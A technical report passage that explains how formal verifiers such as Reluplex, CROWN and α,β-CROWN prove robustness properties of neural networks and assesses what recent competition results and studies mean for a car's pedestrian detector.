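Reluplex, the 2017 verifier that Katz and colleagues used on the ACAS Xu networks, tries to avoid listing combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by treating a ReLU's input and output as separate variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. To look for y ≥ 1.5 in the small network, it might set h₁ to 1 and h₂ to 0.5 while x is still 0. Correcting h₁ means moving x to 1, but then h₂ has to be 0 and y falls to 1. Because each repair breaks something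 else, Reluplex stops after repairing the same ReLU five times and splits the problem into the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. It finds a contradiction in both and reports that no solution exists.

Sometimes the repairs succeed without a split. In an example with the same two ReLUs, Katz and colleagues ask whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1, and the procedure arrives at x = 0.5.

### Linear bounds through many layers

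The exact encoding becomes much easier to solve if a₁ can take any value from 0 to 1. Adding the encoding's last two constraints then gives 2h₁ ≤ x + 1, which is the upper line again. The relaxed encoding is slightly too loose, but it leaves no combinations to check.

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, applies such lines to whole networks without a solver. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

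αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Stable ReLUs need no approximation, because they equal either z or 0 throughout. To find an upper bound, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative, then substitutes the weighted sums of the layer before. At the input, what remains is a single weighted sum of the pixel values, and a simple formula gives its maximum over the input set. CROWN also needs l and u for every ReLU, so it runs the same calculation for the earlier layers first.

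CROWN's running time grows in proportion to m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons, so doubling the width of every layer multiplies the time by about eight. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. Reluplex could take several hours for a network with 300. CROWN is sound but incomplete, meaning that any property it proves is true, but it may fail to prove some true properties.

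The toy network with two inputs shows where CROWN gets stuck. Its output is y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the property is that y is never positive. The first ReLU has a negative weight and gets the lower line 2αx₁. The input of the other lies between −2 and 1, so its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3. Together they give

y ≤ −2αx₁ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3

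CROWN's rule for choosing the slope sets α to 1 here, so the right-hand side can reach 7/3. This bound is looser than the bound of 1 from interval arithmetic. The best choice, α = 1/6, cancels x₁ and lowers the bound to 2/3.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) finds good slopes with the kind of gradient steps used to train a network, but adjusts α instead of the weights. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early makes the bound looser but never unsound. In deeper networks, better slopes also narrow the ranges between l and u in the middle layers, which improves the lines there. A solver that treats those ranges as fixed can't do this, so the optimised bounds are sometimes tighter than the solver's. For the toy network, however, no slope gives a bound below 2/3, so the property remains unproved although it is true.

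### Branch and bound

The remedy is to combine cheap bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for the whole input set. If the bound is not good enough, it picks a ReLU that could switch, divides the set according to the sign of that ReLU's input, and computes a new bound for each part. For the toy network, this produces:

| Part of the input set | Upper bound on y |
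|---|---|
| Everything | 2/3 |
| x₁ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| x₁ ≥ 0 | 1/2 |
| x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | 0 |
| x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |

Where x₁ is at most 0, both ReLUs are zero and the verifier is finished with that half. The other half still has a bound of 1/2, so the verifier splits it again. In these two quarters the network is a weighted sum, −x₁ − x₂ in one and −2x₁ in the other, and neither can be positive. Together, the bounds for the three parts prove the property.

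Verifiers can also split the input, as in the example with two halves. This suits a network with five inputs, but halving the range of every value in a SMIRK image would create 2^1,082,880 parts. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on ReLUs. Which ReLU they split first greatly affects the running time, so they estimate how much each split would improve the bound.

Splitting on ReLUs must end, because a network has only finitely many of them. This makes branch and bound complete, but only if the bounds take account of the conditions that define each part. Suppose a verifier wants to show that y ≥ −0.5 in the small network with one input, and has split on both ReLUs. In the part where h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, the output is y = x. No x in this part is negative, but a program that keeps only the formula y = x and the original range of x computes a lower bound of −1. It has no ReLUs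 left to split, so it cannot finish the proof. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with CROWN-type bounds is incomplete for this reason, and use a slower linear solver on the parts that these bounds cannot settle.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for that solver. Since x ≥ 0 in this part, subtracting any non-negative multiple of x can only lower the value:

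y = x ≥ x − βx for every β ≥ 0

Setting β to 1 gives y ≥ 0, as required. The program searches for good values of β the same way it does for α. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these bounds is sound and complete.

Their measurements show the benefit of bounds that are quick to compute. They used 100 robustness properties of a small classifier for colour photographs, with a one-hour limit for each property. An older verifier that called a linear solver for every part created about 1,000 branches per property, took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36 per cent of the properties. The new method created about 208,000 branches per property but took only 118 seconds on average and ran out of time on 3 per cent. It was faster despite the extra branches because graphics processors can bound many parts at once. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition entry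 of α,β-CROWN now combines all these techniques and, for smaller networks, also uses the encoding with 0-or-1 variables.

### A logical puzzle inside a network

No known algorithm avoids the risk of an explosion in the number of cases. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one set of linear conditions and produces an output that meets another is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as many well-known problems for which nobody has found a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

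The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use an example with four statements, here called A to D, each of which may be true or false:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

The question is whether some choice makes the whole formula true. The network has an input for each statement, a to d, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not A" as 1 − a and "A or B or C" as

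1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The output adds up the three brackets, so it reaches 3 only if all of them are true. Setting every input to 0 gives 2, because the first bracket fails. Setting b and d to 1 and the others to 0 gives 3, which solves the puzzle.

Networks accept fractions, however, and setting all four inputs to ½ also gives 3 without corresponding to any choice of true and false. The network therefore needs a second output for each input:

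ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½

This is the small network from the start of the section, shifted by ½, and it equals 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. The verifier must check that the sum never reaches 3 while all these extra outputs are 0. A counterexample is a solution to the puzzle, and a proof shows that the puzzle has none. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. Katz and colleagues published a similar proof in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found that its check on the inputs also accepted fractions, and repaired it.

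Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains as hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, or for networks whose weights and constants take only three values (zero, one positive and one negative). The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Once the set of active ReLUs is fixed, the remaining problem is linear and solvable in polynomial time.

The NP-completeness theorem describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with network size, but it doesn't set a size at which verification becomes impractical. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for regulating AI with statistical tests, that NP-completeness makes formal verification "computationally intractable for networks exceeding a few thousand neurons". The theorem is also no argument against incomplete verifiers, and a proof from CROWN for a network with over 10,000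 neurons is as valid as one from Reluplex. Levy and Perl's description does fit early complete verifiers, which were slow even on small networks.

A network trained for a practical task can take far fewer splits to verify than one built to encode a puzzle. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved their two properties about an intruder straight ahead with an average of about 900 splits and eight minutes per proof. Often, after they split on a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds fixed all the others. But on another property, Reluplex ran out of time for 4 of 45 networks.

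A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Wang and colleagues tried to prove robustness around 1,000 test images for each of several networks. They settled every image for a ResNet that classifies colour photographs, taking 1.6 seconds on average. For a network with only five layers of 100 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, they left about 14 per cent of the images undecided despite spending 102 seconds on each. An assessor usually has to run the verifier to find out whether it can handle a given detector.

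### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the proof about a network with a statistical guarantee about a modified one. To classify an image x, it adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs an ordinary classifier f on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g gives the label that f would return most often over all possible noise.

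In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how stable g is. If f returns "pedestrian" for at least a share p of the noisy copies of x, and p is more than one half, then g also returns "pedestrian" for every image closer to x than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The guarantee covers every change within this distance, including any that an attacker chooses. It holds because a small shift of x barely alters the distribution of noisy images that f receives, so the share of "pedestrian" answers can only change gradually.

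Nobody can try all possible noise, so p has to come from a sample. Suppose f returns "pedestrian" for all 1,000 noisy copies. If the true share were below 0.993, this would happen in fewer than one in a thousand runs. An engineer who accepts this error probability can use p = 0.993. With σ = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, R is about 0.62. In a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, this allows a change of about 1.4 brightness levels in every value at once, or of 157 levels in a single value.

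The 0.1 per cent error probability applies to the sampling for each image, so an engineer who certifies 1,000 images should expect up to one false certificate. The guarantee covers only g, not f. A car that relied on it would have to run g, which requires 10,000 runs of the network every second at 1,000 noisy copies per image and ten images a second. More noise increases R for a given p, but f then has to recognise pedestrians in noisier images. However, the method works with networks of any size and design because it uses only their outputs.

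RoMA, the method that Levy and Perl recommend, also samples random changes to an image, but it estimates how likely such a change is to cause an error in the original network. It assumes that the highest confidence in a wrong label follows a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. In the tests that Levy and Perl cite, on networks small enough for an exact count, the estimates were within 1 per cent of the true values. A very low probability of error does not rule out an adversarial example, because random changes rarely produce one.

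### Proved, counterexample or unknown

A verifier can report a proof of the property, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result. A proof means that the property holds for every input in the set, provided the verifier is sound in practice as well as in theory. Computers round numbers, and in the toy network the largest possible output is exactly 0, so even a tiny rounding error could change the result. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Their program monitored the accumulated error, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

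A counterexample is easier to trust than a proof because anyone can run the network on it and check the output. The organisers of the 2026 verification competition checked every submitted counterexample this way. They required the input to lie exactly within the stated set. If the output violated the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, they did not count the counterexample against a verifier that had proved the property. A bound that is too loose to prove a property does not show that a counterexample exists. For the small network, interval arithmetic gave an upper limit of 2, but no input produces that output.

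"Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or that its bounds were too loose. A verifier can return it even when the property is true, as interval arithmetic would have done for the small network. Wang and colleagues saw the same with a network trained to resist adversarial changes, which they tested on 200 images of handwritten digits. For 153 of the images, the network's label was correct and an attack found no counterexample. CROWN alone proved robustness for 2 of these 153 and left 151 unknown. Adding branch and bound raised the number of proofs to 141, so the network was in fact robust on about nine in ten of the images CROWN had left unknown. The remaining 12 may or may not have counterexamples.

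If a verifier returns "unknown" for an image of a pedestrian, the assessor has learned very little about the detector. The assessor can allow more time, use tighter bounds or choose a smaller input set, but has no proof for that image until one of these succeeds. Counting unknowns is a bad way to compare two detectors, because the more accurate one may have more unknowns simply because it has more ReLUs that can switch.

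## Judging what verifiers have proved about vision networks

In November, Ladner and colleagues published the report on VNN-COMP 2026, the latest round of the annual contest between verifiers. A program earned 10 points for each property it settled correctly and nothing for answering "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The best programs now settle most of the properties. An assessor therefore has to ask how much these properties resemble what a pedestrian detector must do.

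### The leading verifiers

Thirteen programs took part in VNN-COMP 2025, a competition for neural network verifiers. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, settling 3,164 of 3,373 properties. It had also won the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 1,814 points.

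Vibecheck came second, with 2,279 points and 3,108 settled properties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines published methods with a solver for splitting that its developers call "maybe new". Bak also helps to organise the competition, but the organisers ran every program themselves on hardware of equal cost. Vibecheck beat programs that research groups had developed over several years, and the organisers found no wrong answers among its results. If AI can produce a competitive verifier in two months, a shortage of good verifiers is unlikely to be holding back proofs about vehicles.

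### Small images and small changes

The competition's vision tasks are much easier than perception on the road. α,β-CROWN achieved the following results on five of them:

| Network | Images | Permitted changes | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced YOLOv2 detector | 52 × 52 pixels | small changes to every value | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two small transformers | 32 × 32 | one brightness level | 123 | 0 | 77 |
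| VGG-16 classifier | 224 × 224 | from one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom classifiers | 56 × 32 | camera shifts of about 0.00001 m or turns of 0.00025° | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| German road-sign classifiers | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 1 to 15 brightness levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The detector is the one most similar to SMIRK's, but its designers replaced most of the original YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. They also trained it on adversarial examples, which tends to make robustness easier to prove. Each of its input images contains 8,112 values, and a SMIRK image contains 133 times as many.

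Transformers are networks that compare all parts of an image with each other, a step called attention. The two in the competition have only two and three layers, and they misclassify about four in ten unaltered photographs. The designers left out photographs for which a simple method found a proof or an attack found a counterexample. The 123 proofs therefore measure how well α,β-CROWN handles hard cases, and are of little use for estimating how often the transformers are robust.

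How hard a network is to verify depends less on its number of parameters than on how many of its ReLUs can switch between active and inactive within the input set. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG-16, even though that network has 138 million parameters, about 18 times as many as SMIRK's detector. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's calculation fixed.

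The MetaRoom proofs cover camera movements too small for a driver to notice, such as a shift of 0.00001 metres. A car travelling at 70 km/h moves that far in half a microsecond, and it moves almost two metres between consecutive SMIRK images. In the road-sign benchmark, which allowed larger changes to the pixels, no program in the competition proved any property.

Carmakers publish little about the networks in their production cars, so this comparison relies on SMIRK's off-the-shelf detector instead. Only one network in the competition, a Collins Aerospace model with 1.2 million input values, takes inputs similar in size to SMIRK's. All six of its properties were false. The competition produced proofs about a very large network and a very small detector, but none about a detector of SMIRK's size with full-sized images.

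Another task comes closer to testing a property that is useful for driving. A generator network draws a picture of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from it. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance for a small range of distances and surroundings. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 of these properties and found counterexamples to 12. The pictures measure at most 64 by 64 pixels. The proofs also depend on the generator, as do the lane-marking proofs by Serrano and colleagues.

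### Training networks to make proofs easier

Instead of changing the verifier, engineers can train the network to be easier to verify. Certified training uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on the loss over all permitted changes to each training example, and reduces that bound along with the ordinary loss. This favours weights that keep the computed ranges narrow, so fewer ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, and verifiers need fewer splits.

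Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a recent version of this method, which mixes the bound with the loss on adversarial examples. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. For each classifier, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. Ladner and colleagues report these results, in per cent of the images:

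| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

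Researchers call the figure in the "correct and proved robust" column certified accuracy. In the first row, the network labels 83.54 per cent of the photographs correctly, and the verifier proves robustness for 66.04 per cent. Timeouts account for at most 6.58 points of the gap, so for at least 10.9 per cent of the photographs, the network's answer is correct but some change of no more than two brightness levels makes it wrong.

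The wide network in the second row has lower certified accuracy than the standard network but more than twice as many timeouts. If the property were true in every case that timed out, certified accuracy would be 74.6 per cent for the wide network and 72.6 per cent for the standard one, so these results don't establish which is more robust. The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks add up to almost five weeks of computing time.

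Training a network to withstand larger changes lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Training for eight brightness levels instead of two reduced the standard network's accuracy on such images from 83.54 to 57.19 per cent, and even eight levels do not cover a change in weather. A carmaker would be unlikely to accept a comparable loss of accuracy in a pedestrian detector, because the detector would miss more people in unaltered images.

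### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

In *Testing Between the Test Cases* (September 2026), Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher verify networks against changes that drivers encounter. The study uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained four end-to-end networks that turn a camera image into a steering command, two for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. For each road, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other from clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. A simulated Tesla Model 3 drives at a constant 32 km/h, and the network controls only the steering.

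Large networks take longer to verify, so Ghalan and colleagues trained a "teacher" network for each road and then trained smaller "students" to imitate it. The teachers resemble PilotNet, a steering network published in 2016, and have about 107,000 ReLUs each. The highway students have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial students have 50,944 and 101,888. The largest student is nearly as big as its teacher but far smaller than the systems that now drive cars end to end.

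The input set consists of blends between two images. At each camera position, the simulator draws the road once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. The blend with strength s is

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_fog − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1

A single number, s, sets where every pixel lies between its brightness in the clear image and its brightness in the foggy one. A lane marking with a brightness of 200 in the clear image and 120 in the foggy one has a brightness of 160 at s = 0.5. Because all pixels depend on s, the set of images can range from a clear day to thick fog without including the meaningless images that would arise if each pixel could change separately by a large amount. The verifier divides the range of s into 16 parts and uses CROWN to bound the steering command on each. With only four parts, the bound for one network and condition was 7 per cent above the limit.

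This limit comes from the width of the lane. The lane measures 3.5 metres and the car 2.164 metres including its mirrors, so a centred car can move sideways by

(3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres

before part of it leaves the lane. A constant steering error Δδ makes the car turn away from its path. After T seconds it has moved sideways by

v²T²Δδ / (2L)

where v is the speed (8.94 metres per second) and L the distance between the axles (3.005 metres). With T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 metres.

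A single image with a large steering error does little harm if the next image corrects it. Ghalan and colleagues therefore average the error over the route, using camera positions about 14 metres apart. They define error as the difference from the same network's steering command for the clear image. The verifier certifies the network if no choice of strengths, one for each position, pushes the average beyond 0.84 degrees in either direction. The arterial road has 133 positions, so testing every combination of ten strengths per position would require 10¹³³ drives. The verifier covers all strengths in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

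### The proofs compared with the drives

Ghalan and colleagues then compared the verdicts with simulated drives, three laps for each network and condition. The distances below show how far the car strayed from the middle of the lane at worst:

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
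| Highway, all conditions | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

The verdict matched the drive in 10 of the 12 cases, and no certified network left its lane. This is a good result for a calculation that never simulates the car's movement. (In clear conditions the certificate is empty, because it compares the clear image with itself.)

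The last row is less reassuring, because the certified drive in low sun used up the entire 0.668 metres, while the night drive, which was not certified, stayed much closer to the middle. The method measures how much the weather changes the steering, not how well the network steers to begin with, and this network already strayed 0.40 metres in clear conditions. A certificate therefore has to be read together with the results of a clear-weather drive, because the error caused by the weather can add to the error the network already makes.

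The two networks that drove cleanly without a certificate are the same network, tested in fog and at night. In each drive, the simulator kept the fog or darkness at one strength for the whole road, and no single strength pushes the average error beyond the limit. The verifier allowed the strength to differ at every position, and it found sequences in which the steering errors are all in the same direction and their average reaches 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. These are genuine counterexamples to the property, so a tighter verifier would not have certified the network either.

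They matter only if such sequences occur on roads. Fog can be patchy, but it would have to thicken and thin in exactly the wrong places. Because daylight doesn't turn to night and back every 14 metres, the property is stricter than night driving requires, and an assessor could reasonably replace it with one that allows the strength to change only slowly.

### Failures between clear weather and thick fog

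The study reports that the arterial network trained only on clear images had an average steering error of 0.69 times the limit in full-strength fog and 0.37 times the limit in full-strength low sun. A check of only the full-strength images would have passed the network in both conditions. Its worst errors occurred at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit at a strength of 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times the limit at 0.60 in low sun.

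A network can do worse in light fog than in thick fog because its output is a non-linear function of s, and training on clear images does not make its error grow steadily with s. Testing only the two ends of a range is therefore unsafe, since the error may be larger in between. The verifier has an advantage because it can search the whole range.

But the drives do not confirm these particular failures, because Ghalan and colleagues drove only at full strength and left intermediate strengths to future work. The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, which they explain by the errors at 0.41 and 0.60. That explanation fails because an error at a strength of 0.41 cannot push a car out of its lane when the strength is 1. The average error at full strength was within the limit, so the two cases also show that an average within the limit does not guarantee a safe drive.

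### What the steering proofs leave out

One likely reason is the averaging. The limit of 0.84 degrees assumes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, in which the car travels about 17 metres, but the method applies it to the average over the whole route. Suppose the error is ten times the limit at seven neighbouring positions, a stretch of about 100 metres, and zero at the other 126. The average is then

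7 × 10 / 133 ≈ 0.53

times the limit, and the network is certified although the car would leave its lane on that stretch. Errors to the left and right on different bends can also cancel out. Ghalan and colleagues first tried the worst single image instead of the average, but that rejected networks that drove cleanly. An average over a few neighbouring positions might avoid both problems.

The choice of T is another weakness. Ghalan and colleagues set it to 1.85 seconds to match the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway, so the agreement on the highway partly results from that choice. They kept the same value for the arterial road, which makes that road the fairer test. The highway verdicts stay the same over a range of T whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. That range includes 1.5 seconds, a typical time for drivers to react to a surprise.

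The arterial results are more sensitive, because the limit depends on the square of T. If T were 1.5 seconds, the limit would be about 1.5 times as high. The predicted failure in fog would disappear, because the bound there, 1.01 times the old limit, is 0.66 times the new one. The sequences that prevented the other network from being certified in fog and at night would also fall within the new limit. The network trained only on clear images would still be predicted to fail in low sun, where the bound is 1.23 times the new limit, and at night, where it was about 13 times the old limit.

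The blends may not look like real weather. In a standard model of fog, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object falls exponentially with distance. Suppose that in thick fog 10 per cent of the light arrives from an object 50 metres away and 63 per cent from one 10 metres away. In fog half as dense, the shares are 32 and 79 per cent. A blend of the clear and thick-fog images would need a strength of 0.76 to match the distant object and 0.56 to match the near one, but a blend has the same strength across the whole image. Blends have a similar problem with sunlight, because shadows move and lengthen as the sun sinks, while a blend fades one fixed pattern of shadows into another.

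Ghalan and colleagues tried the standard fog model. Its images looked much like the simulator's, but the network reacted far more strongly to them, so they went back to blending rendered images. Images that look right to people can still affect a network differently from real ones, which is a reason for caution about every artificial image in this field, including the blends. The method couldn't handle rain, because CARLA draws it with random elements that differ from one image to the next. They also rejected a collection of real photographs because its clear and foggy pictures came from separate drives and didn't line up exactly.

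Finally, the proofs cover only the positions from which a camera captured images. They do not cover the 14 metres between two positions or the view from a car that has drifted to one side. That view is unfamiliar to the network, so the car may then steer worse.

Each certificate also applies only to one trained network. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more student networks for the arterial road on all four conditions, in two sizes with eight random seeds per size, and none passed a stricter driving test. An assessor would have to repeat the verification after every retraining, as with the 50 copies of ResNet-50.

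Blending rendered images would suit SMIRK, whose developers already use a simulator. For each scene with a pedestrian, the property could require at least one correct box at every blend from clear weather to fog. The property would not need an average over a route or a value for T, because a missed pedestrian is an error in the image where it occurs. Somebody would still have to verify a detector with 191 layers and show that the blends resemble fog.

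### When the camera moves

A car's camera shakes, tilts under braking and may be slightly misaligned after a repair. Even small rotations move the image a long way compared with the limits in the competition. If a camera like the one in the steering study has a 90-degree view and produces images 640 pixels wide, a one-degree turn shifts the centre of the picture by between five and six pixels.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, verify networks against camera movements. A homography is the formula that converts one view of a flat surface into another. The researchers, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, calculate how each pixel's value changes as the camera turns or shifts. They enclose the resulting curve between straight-line segments and pass these to a verifier.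 The method needs only the original photograph and the camera's geometry, not a simulator or three-dimensional scan.

Researchers tested road-sign networks from the competition with turns of up to five degrees and shifts of up to one metre. The verifier proved robustness in none of the cases, but it ran out of time in 178 of them, so the networks may be robust in some of those. Results were better for classifiers of handwritten digits, where the verifier proved robustness to sideways turns for 76 per cent of the images at one degree, 25 per cent at five degrees and none at ten.

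A classifier that tells pilots whether the runway is visible is closer to practical use, but its developers had not trained it for robustness. The verifier certified it on 16 per cent of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and on 1 per cent for turns of one degree. Ten centimetres is 10,000 times the typical shift in the MetaRoom tasks, where α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that a high success rate means little unless the size of the input set is also given.

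The formula for shifts requires a flat scene, such as a road sign or a lane marking. A pedestrian stands in front of a more distant background, so when the camera moves sideways, the two move by different amounts in the image. The movement also reveals parts of the background that a single photograph doesn't contain. Pure rotation avoids both problems because the camera stays in the same place. The method could therefore cover a camera that tilts towards the road when the car brakes, even with pedestrians in view, but not the car's movement towards them.

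### Statistical guarantees for detectors and segmentation

Some perception networks perform segmentation, assigning a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. An image of SMIRK's size gets 360,960 labels, and a robustness property has to constrain all those that matter. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Vanderbilt University's verification program, concludes that high-dimensional segmentation "defeats exact verification". For such networks, the program instead offers a statistical guarantee, which the researchers have used on networks that outline lungs in X-rays.

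The method was also tried on the competition's small YOLO detector. The program draws random altered images from the input set and uses them to train a simple stand-in for the network. It then compares the stand-in with the real network on 9,230 further random images, and widens the stand-in's range of outputs by enough to cover almost all the differences. If the widened range contains no unsafe output, the program reports that the property holds. The method guarantees, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that at least 99.9 per cent of new random images from the same source produce outputs within the range.

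The program confirmed all three properties that Tumlin and colleagues selected, in about two minutes each. But α,β-CROWN can do better for this detector, since it proved 66 of the 72 properties for every image in the set. The statistical method is useful for networks that are too large for a proof, because its running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process an image.

The guarantee allows one random image in a thousand to fall outside the computed range, and adversarial examples may be among these exceptions. This rate also refers to random changes to one photograph. It is not the probability of missing a pedestrian on the road, so an assessor cannot use it as that probability when calculating crash risk.

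### Wrong answers in the competition

All of this evidence depends on the verifiers working correctly. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 1,135 wrong answers, including both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the check. Agate, an early version of a new program, gave 955 of them and had a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Five programs gave none, including Vibecheck and PyRAT.

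A verifier with no recorded errors may still be unsound, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers and can expose a false proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample. On the transformer task, the program ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be false. The task's designers had removed the photographs for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the task may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. On another task, where 8 of the 72 properties were false, the organisers marked ACT wrong on 7 of those 8.

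Two tasks exist mainly to catch verifiers' errors. SoundnessBench contains properties with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on this task, and NeuralSAT gave eight of its wrong answers there. The other task turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs an attack and then CROWN, gave 14 wrong answers on it, even though CROWN is sound in theory.

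### Rounding errors

Rounding could explain some of these errors. In the puzzle networks, a counterexample must produce an output of at least 1, and a correct solution produces exactly 1, so a tiny rounding error can change the verdict. Because computers round, the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network performs millions of additions, and different processors perform them in different orders.

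Kaulen and colleagues, who organised the 2025 competition, found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. They therefore counted the verifiers' wrong answers with and without a tolerance for rounding. Without one, there were 62. When they also accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the property by up to 0.000001, more claims that a property held appeared to be false, and the count rose to 495. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which samples the network's outputs and can report that a property holds without having proved it.

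For 2026, the organisers checked all counterexamples with fixed versions of the same software. This makes the results repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle which answer is right in borderline cases. The computer in a car may also round numbers differently. To save memory and energy, engineers often store each of a network's weights in 8 bits, and a proof about the original weights does not cover the rounded ones.

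Tumlin and colleagues can include rounded weights in a proof. They allowed the weights in one layer of a handwritten-digit classifier to vary by about as much as 8-bit rounding would change them. Their program proved that the classifier's answer stayed the same for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The program does not yet model the arithmetic of a low-precision processor, so the proof does not fully cover the network as it runs in a car.

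Developers can account for a verifier's own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say it remains sound despite rounding on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics processors, which are much faster. An assessor can also demand a safety margin. If the property requires the score for "pedestrian" to exceed the threshold by 0.01 instead of just reaching it, errors in the sixth decimal place no longer matter.

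### Proofs that another program can check

Users can check a counterexample themselves, but to accept a proof they normally have to trust a large program that runs on a graphics processor. To avoid this, the verifier can record the steps of its proof so that a much smaller program can check them.

The toy network with two inputs shows what such a record could contain. The property was that y is never positive, and the verifier split the input set into three parts. In the part where x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is y = −x₁ − x₂. The record would include this formula and the two facts that prove the bound, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. A checker adds the two inequalities to get x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so y ≤ 0. It does the same for the other parts, then confirms that the three together cover every permitted input. The checker can use exact fractions throughout to avoid rounding errors, and it doesn't require information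 about how the verifier chose its splits.

The proof record for a real network can be enormous. Wang and colleagues' verifier created about 208,000 branches per property for a small classifier, and each finished branch would need an entry. The organisers of the 2025 and 2026 competitions describe mandatory proof records as a longer-term goal, so for now the contest accepts "proved" without one.

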